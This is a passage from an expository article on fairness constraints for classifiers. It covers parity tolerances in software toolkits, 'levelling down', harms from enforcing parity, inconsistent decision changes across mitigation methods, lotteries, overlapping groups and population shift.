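They also tried training under a constraint until the disparity fell to a set level and then post-processing the result. On the exam and census data, the results usually fell between those of constrained training alone and post-processing alone. Both of these methods worked poorly with many groups and labels. With eight groups, 16 labels and a tolerance of 0.05 on equalised odds, the violation fell from 0.71 without a constraint to 0.35 with constrained training and 0.26 with post-processing. Accuracy fell from 56% to 49% and 46% respectively.

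### Setting a tolerance in software

Fairlearn, an open-source Python package, implements the game of Agarwal and colleagues. The user sets a bound on the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate. To keep the parity gap between two groups of equal size within 0.1, this bound should be 0.05. If one of the two groups makes up 90% of the population, it should be 0.09. With more than two groups, a bound of half the desired gap is always small enough.

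Fairlearn also accepts a bound on the ratio of each group's rate to the overall rate. A bound of 0.8 allows rates from 0.8 to 1.25 times the overall rate, so the lowest group's rate can be as little as 64% of the highest group's, below the 80% required by the four-fifths rule. A bound of 0.9 would satisfy the rule by keeping the lowest rate at or above 81% of the highest.

AIF360, a toolkit that IBM developed, includes a version of the reject-option rule of Kamiran, Karim and Zhang. The user sets lower and upper limits on the difference in acceptance rates between groups. The software searches for the threshold and the width of the uncertain band that give the best balanced accuracy within those limits.

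Cruz and Hardt's error-parity package, released for equalised odds, lets the user set a tolerance that limits the difference between any two groups in both the true and the false positive rate. For demographic parity with two labels and two groups, searching for β gives the user the same control over the difference in positive prediction rates.

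## 2018 to 2026: whose decisions change

A tolerance limits the difference between two groups' acceptance rates, but it does not determine which people a classifier accepts. Two classifiers can have the same accuracy and parity gap and still make different decisions about many people.

### Two ways to close a gap

An organisation can close a gap by accepting more of the disadvantaged group, rejecting more of the favoured group, or both. The table compares these options in the uniform-score population with equal groups.

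| Rule | Accepted, group 1 | Accepted, group −1 | Parity gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.25 | 28.75% |
| Fewest errors at ε = 0.1 | 55% | 45% | 0.10 | 29.20% |
| Only reject more of group 1 | 47.5% | 37.5% | 0.10 | 29.65% |
| Only accept more of group −1 | 62.5% | 52.5% | 0.10 | 29.65% |
| Accept at least 45% of each group | 62.5% | 45% | 0.175 | 28.98% |

The rule with the fewest errors changes decisions in both groups, because both have people close to the threshold, where changing a decision adds few errors. For every 1,000 people in each group, it rejects 75 more from group 1 and accepts 75 more from group −1. If the groups differ in size, the smaller group's rate moves further. The one-sided rules, which change decisions in only one group, also change 150 decisions, but they change decisions up to twice as far from the threshold and add twice as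 many errors.

The 75 rejections help other applicants only if places are limited. If an employer has 1,000 jobs for these 2,000 applicants, each rejection in group 1 frees a job for someone in group −1. If a lender has enough money for every good applicant, the rejections only make the two rates more similar. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, which means making a better-off group worse off solely to reduce a disparity. They object that it harms people needlessly, shows a lack of equal concern and wastes a chance to help disadvantaged groups. They think developers can rarely justify it.

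Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, show how much the choice of method affects whose decisions change. They trained a neural network on the Adult data and applied several corrections for parity between men and women. "Accepted" here means the model predicts an income above $50,000.

| Method | Men accepted | Women accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.9% | 8.8% | 84.5% |
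| Reject-option rule | 9.3% | 8.8% | 82.3% |
| Adversarial training | 14.5% | 14.1% | 83.2% |
| Re-encoding the data to hide the group | 17.4% | 17.9% | 81.7% |

The reject-option rule closed the gap solely by accepting fewer men. It did the same on the COMPAS data, where the share of white defendants with the favourable prediction fell from 74% to 42% and the share of black defendants stayed at 40%. The published rule also accepts disadvantaged people in the uncertain band, so these tests apparently used only the half of the rule that rejects advantaged people.

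Levelling down also occurs outside benchmarks. Under a legal settlement, Meta introduced a system to reduce differences between groups in who sees certain ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system improved the settlement's measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

### Ruling out levelling down

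Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. In the last row of the first table, a minimum of 45% does not lower group 1's rate and adds only 0.23 points of error, but the gap stays at 0.175. Meeting ε = 0.1 without lowering group 1's rate requires a minimum of 52.5%, which adds 0.9 points of error, twice the 0.45 points that the tolerance alone adds. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, can combine a tolerance on demographic parity with an option against levelling down.

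Treating wrong rejections as worse than wrong acceptances does not by itself keep the parity constraint from lowering a group's acceptance rate. Suppose a lender considers a wrong rejection 1.27 times as bad as a wrong acceptance, so its break-even threshold is 0.44. Without a constraint, it accepts 70% of group 1 and 45% of group −1. Under its best rule at ε = 0.1, it accepts 62.5% of group 1 and 52.5% of group −1.

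A loss function that compares the groups can work better. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextual coherent risk measures*, train a classifier to minimise a total that, for two groups with shares w₁ and w₂ and average losses L₁ and L₂, has the form

w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + κ·w₁w₂·|L₁ − L₂|, with κ between 0 and 1.

Suppose the groups are equal in size, κ = 1, and the losses are 0.2 and 0.4. The total is 0.35. Raising the first group's loss to 0.4 removes the difference but increases the total to 0.4, so making the better-off group worse off never reduces the total. This would not hold with a larger penalty on the difference.

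### Can parity leave both groups worse off?

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, go further and argue that parity can harm members of both groups. Their main example is diabetes screening, with data on about 15,000 American adults. Medical researchers suggest testing everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, which covers 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To test 75% of each group, a health system would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. There are enough tests for everyone, so this change would benefit nobody. Some Asian Americans would miss a test that is worthwhile for them, and some white Americans would have a test that is not.

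Parity changes the decision for 6% of each group, and the harm to each person affected is small. A threshold of 1.5% implies that early treatment is worth about 67 times the cost of a test. An Asian American with a risk just under 2.2% therefore loses about half the cost of a test by not being tested, and a white American with a risk of 1% loses a third of that cost by being tested.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues prove that, for almost every pair of risk distributions, the rule that is best for each person violates exact parity. They say the spirit of their critique also applies to approximate constraints. The theorem does not extend to them, since a tolerance of 0.12 or more would leave the screening rule unchanged. At ε = 0.1, the rule would have to reduce the gap by only two percentage points, by changing decisions for people very close to the threshold. Their argument still holds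 in principle, because even these small losses have no compensating benefit.

Their second example is a care programme with places for 2% of about 50,000 patients. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues compare enrolling the patients most likely to have high medical costs with a rule that satisfies parity:

| Rule | High-cost patients enrolled | Black patients enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted cost | 758 | 205 |
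| Parity | 747 | 113 |

Enforcing parity takes places away from black patients because the cost-based rule enrols them at a higher rate than white patients, about 3.7% against 1.8%. A tolerance of 0.02 would permit that difference. A minimum rate for black patients would also avoid the harm, since it would not count their higher rate as a violation.

The strongest answer to the critique is that many decisions are unlike screening. When places are limited, one person's rejection is another's acceptance, and the make-up of the selected group may matter in its own right. A college may value both academic preparation and diversity. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues prove that every efficient admissions rule then has a separate threshold for each group, and they concede that a rule with demographic parity can be among the efficient ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in an earlier paper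 of the same title, list other reasons for separate thresholds, such as detention doing more harm in one community or loans improving the long-run distribution of wealth. They nevertheless deny that the usual fairness criteria help to achieve those aims. (Biased labels give a further reason to depart from the scores.)

The remaining disagreement is about whether to set the gap in admission rates or the weight on group membership. In the uniform-score population, suppose a college has places for half of the applicants and adds 0.12 to the score of everyone in group −1. It admits people from group 1 above 0.56 and from group −1 above 0.44, as the best rule for ε = 0.1 does. The two policies differ only when the applicants change. If group −1's scores fell by 0.05, a college that kept the tolerance would have to raise the bonus to 0.17, while one that kept the bonus would see a wider gap. Corbett-Davies,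 Gaebler and colleagues would have the college weigh the consequences directly, which favours choosing the bonus rather than the gap.

### Similar scores, different people

Krco and colleagues also checked whether different methods change the same people's decisions, by comparing five parity methods with the unadjusted model on five datasets. Of the people whose decisions changed under at least one method, fewer than 9% had decisions that changed under all five. On the Credit data the figure was below 2%.

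The overlap on Credit could hardly have exceeded 2.3%, because one method changed only 0.42% of decisions on that dataset and another changed 18.4%. On Adult, the methods changed between 8.6% and 18.9% of decisions, so a much larger overlap was possible.

Running the same method again can also change different people's decisions. The table shows the share of people in the Adult test data whose decisions changed over ten runs.

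| Method | Average per run | Changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds (Hardt and colleagues) | 8.57% | 8.49% |
| Reject-option rule | 11.17% | 11.17% |
| Adversarial training | 11.55% | 4.15% |
| Re-encoding the data | 11.66% | 2.40% |
| Game between learner and constraint-setter | 18.89% | 0.06% |

Post-processing changed decisions for the fewest people, and for nearly the same people every time. This is partly because the post-processing methods apparently adjusted the same trained model in every run. Retraining that model would also move some people across the thresholds. The game-based method performs worst partly because it produces a random mixture of classifiers.

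On Adult, over 37% of the changes made by the game and 15% of those made by re-encoding worked against closing the gap, for instance by rejecting a woman. The best group-aware rule never makes such changes.

Krco and colleagues conclude that choosing between such models on accuracy and parity alone is arbitrary. A man whom one model rejects could ask why the organisation did not use another model with similar accuracy and parity that accepts him. They recommend that developers report how many decisions change, in which direction and for whom. The theory only partly resolves the problem. With the true scores, there is essentially one best ε-fair rule apart from ties, but developers have only estimates, and two equally accurate models can place different people near the threshold.

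### Deciding borderline cases by lottery

Even the best rule sometimes has to decide at random. In the yes-or-no example from 2016, it accepts a random one in seven of group −1's predicted negatives. The objection is that two people with identical files can get different answers, and the organisation can't give the rejected person a reason or tell them what to improve. An applicant could also reapply until they are accepted, unless the organisation records the first result.

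One argument for lotteries is that people with equal scores have equally strong claims, as far as the organisation can tell, and so should have an equal chance. Another is that if many employers used the same scores and the same fixed tie-break, the same people would lose everywhere, while separate draws would spread the losses.

Avoiding an explicit lottery does not remove chance. With adversarial training, about two thirds of the people whose decisions changed in a typical run kept their original decision in at least one other run. Whether the correction affected them depended on the random elements of training, and the odds were unknown, unlike those of an explicit lottery.

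The same reasoning could justify drawing lots among people whose scores differ by less than the model's likely error. If the ε = 0.1 rule in the uniform-score population tossed a coin for everyone within 0.05 of their group's threshold, it would do so for an eighth of the population. The acceptance rates would stay at 55% and 45%, and the error would rise from 29.20% to 29.51%. The extra error seems acceptable when allocating scarce places, but a coin toss seems a poor way to decide whether to jail somebody.

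A lottery for everyone ignores information about merit, so it is much harder to defend than a lottery among ties, which uses all of that information. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues prove that path-specific fairness, which bars race from influencing decisions even through its effects on things like schooling, can require a college to admit every applicant with the same probability.

### Overlapping groups

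A rule can meet the tolerance for two attributes separately and fail badly on their combinations, as in the earlier example of a firm with a 60% acceptance rate for each sex and each ethnicity. But if the combined groups' rates are all within ε of one another, so are the rates for the sexes and for the ethnicities, because each of those is an average of the combined groups' rates.

Subgroups that no constraint covers can also be disadvantaged. On the Adult data, most of the methods Krco and colleagues tested gave one sex favourable predictions at less than half the rate of the other among people under 26, although the ratio across all ages was above 90%. Few people that young earn over $50,000, so a low ratio may correspond to a small difference between the rates.

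Dentcheva and Tian designed their loss function for overlapping groups. For each true label, it averages the groups' losses and adds a penalty for those above the average, then combines the results across labels in the same way. This replaces a separate limit for each pair of groups. They measured equal opportunity, not demographic parity, and trained new classifiers instead of adjusting existing ones.

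In their hardest test, they predicted who has public health insurance, and the groups were ten combinations of sex and race. They trained linear classifiers on 20,000 Californians and tested them on 5,000 people from each of eight states, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows averages over the states. The ratio is the lowest group's true positive rate divided by the highest group's. The last column shows how often a statistical test detected a difference between groups, which would happen in about 5% of tests if there were none.

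| Method | Ratio | F1 score | Difference detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.565 | 0.670 | 8.0% |
| Dentcheva and Tian | 0.665 | 0.669 | 6.4% |
| Game-based training | 0.530 | 0.656 | 15.6% |

The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives found. The new method improves the ratio with almost no loss in F1, but the ordinary classifier had little real disparity to remove, since its low ratio comes largely from chance in small groups. Dentcheva and Tian also found that the penalty between groups had almost no effect on these data and that the improvement came from the penalty between labels. Balancing the labels probably raised every group's true positive rate, which brings the ratio closer to 1 even if the random differences between groups stay the same size.

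### When the population changes

The same experiment is more informative about applying a rule to a new population. With five racial groups, game-based training worked in California, where the researchers had trained the classifier. The ratio rose from 0.737 to 0.776, and the number of runs with a detected difference fell from 21 to 6 out of 100. In Massachusetts, the ratio fell from 0.758 to 0.688, and the number of runs with a detected difference rose from 6 to 35. Over all eight states, the constrained classifier was less fair than the ordinary one. Dentcheva and Tian attribute this to overfitting the constraint to California.

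Post-processing for parity has the same weakness, though fewer kinds of change affect it. If the group thresholds stay fixed, a group's acceptance rate can change by at most the total variation distance between its old and new score distributions. The new gap is therefore at most

ε + d₁ + d₋₁,

where d₁ and d₋₁ are the two distances. In the earlier example, where a fall of 0.05 in group −1's scores widened the gap from 0.1 to about 0.16, the distance is 0.0625 and the gap reaches exactly this limit.

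A change in the groups' shares of the population does not affect the demographic parity gap, because each group's selection rate depends only on its own members, but the thresholds may no longer be optimal. A change in how features relate to true labels does not affect the gap either, as long as the model stays the same, although it can reduce accuracy. Equal opportunity is more sensitive to this kind of change because its rates depend on the labels.

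Calibrating for parity needs no labels, so an organisation can correct its thresholds as soon as new people apply. A lender that aims at equal opportunity, by contrast, may wait years to learn who repaid.
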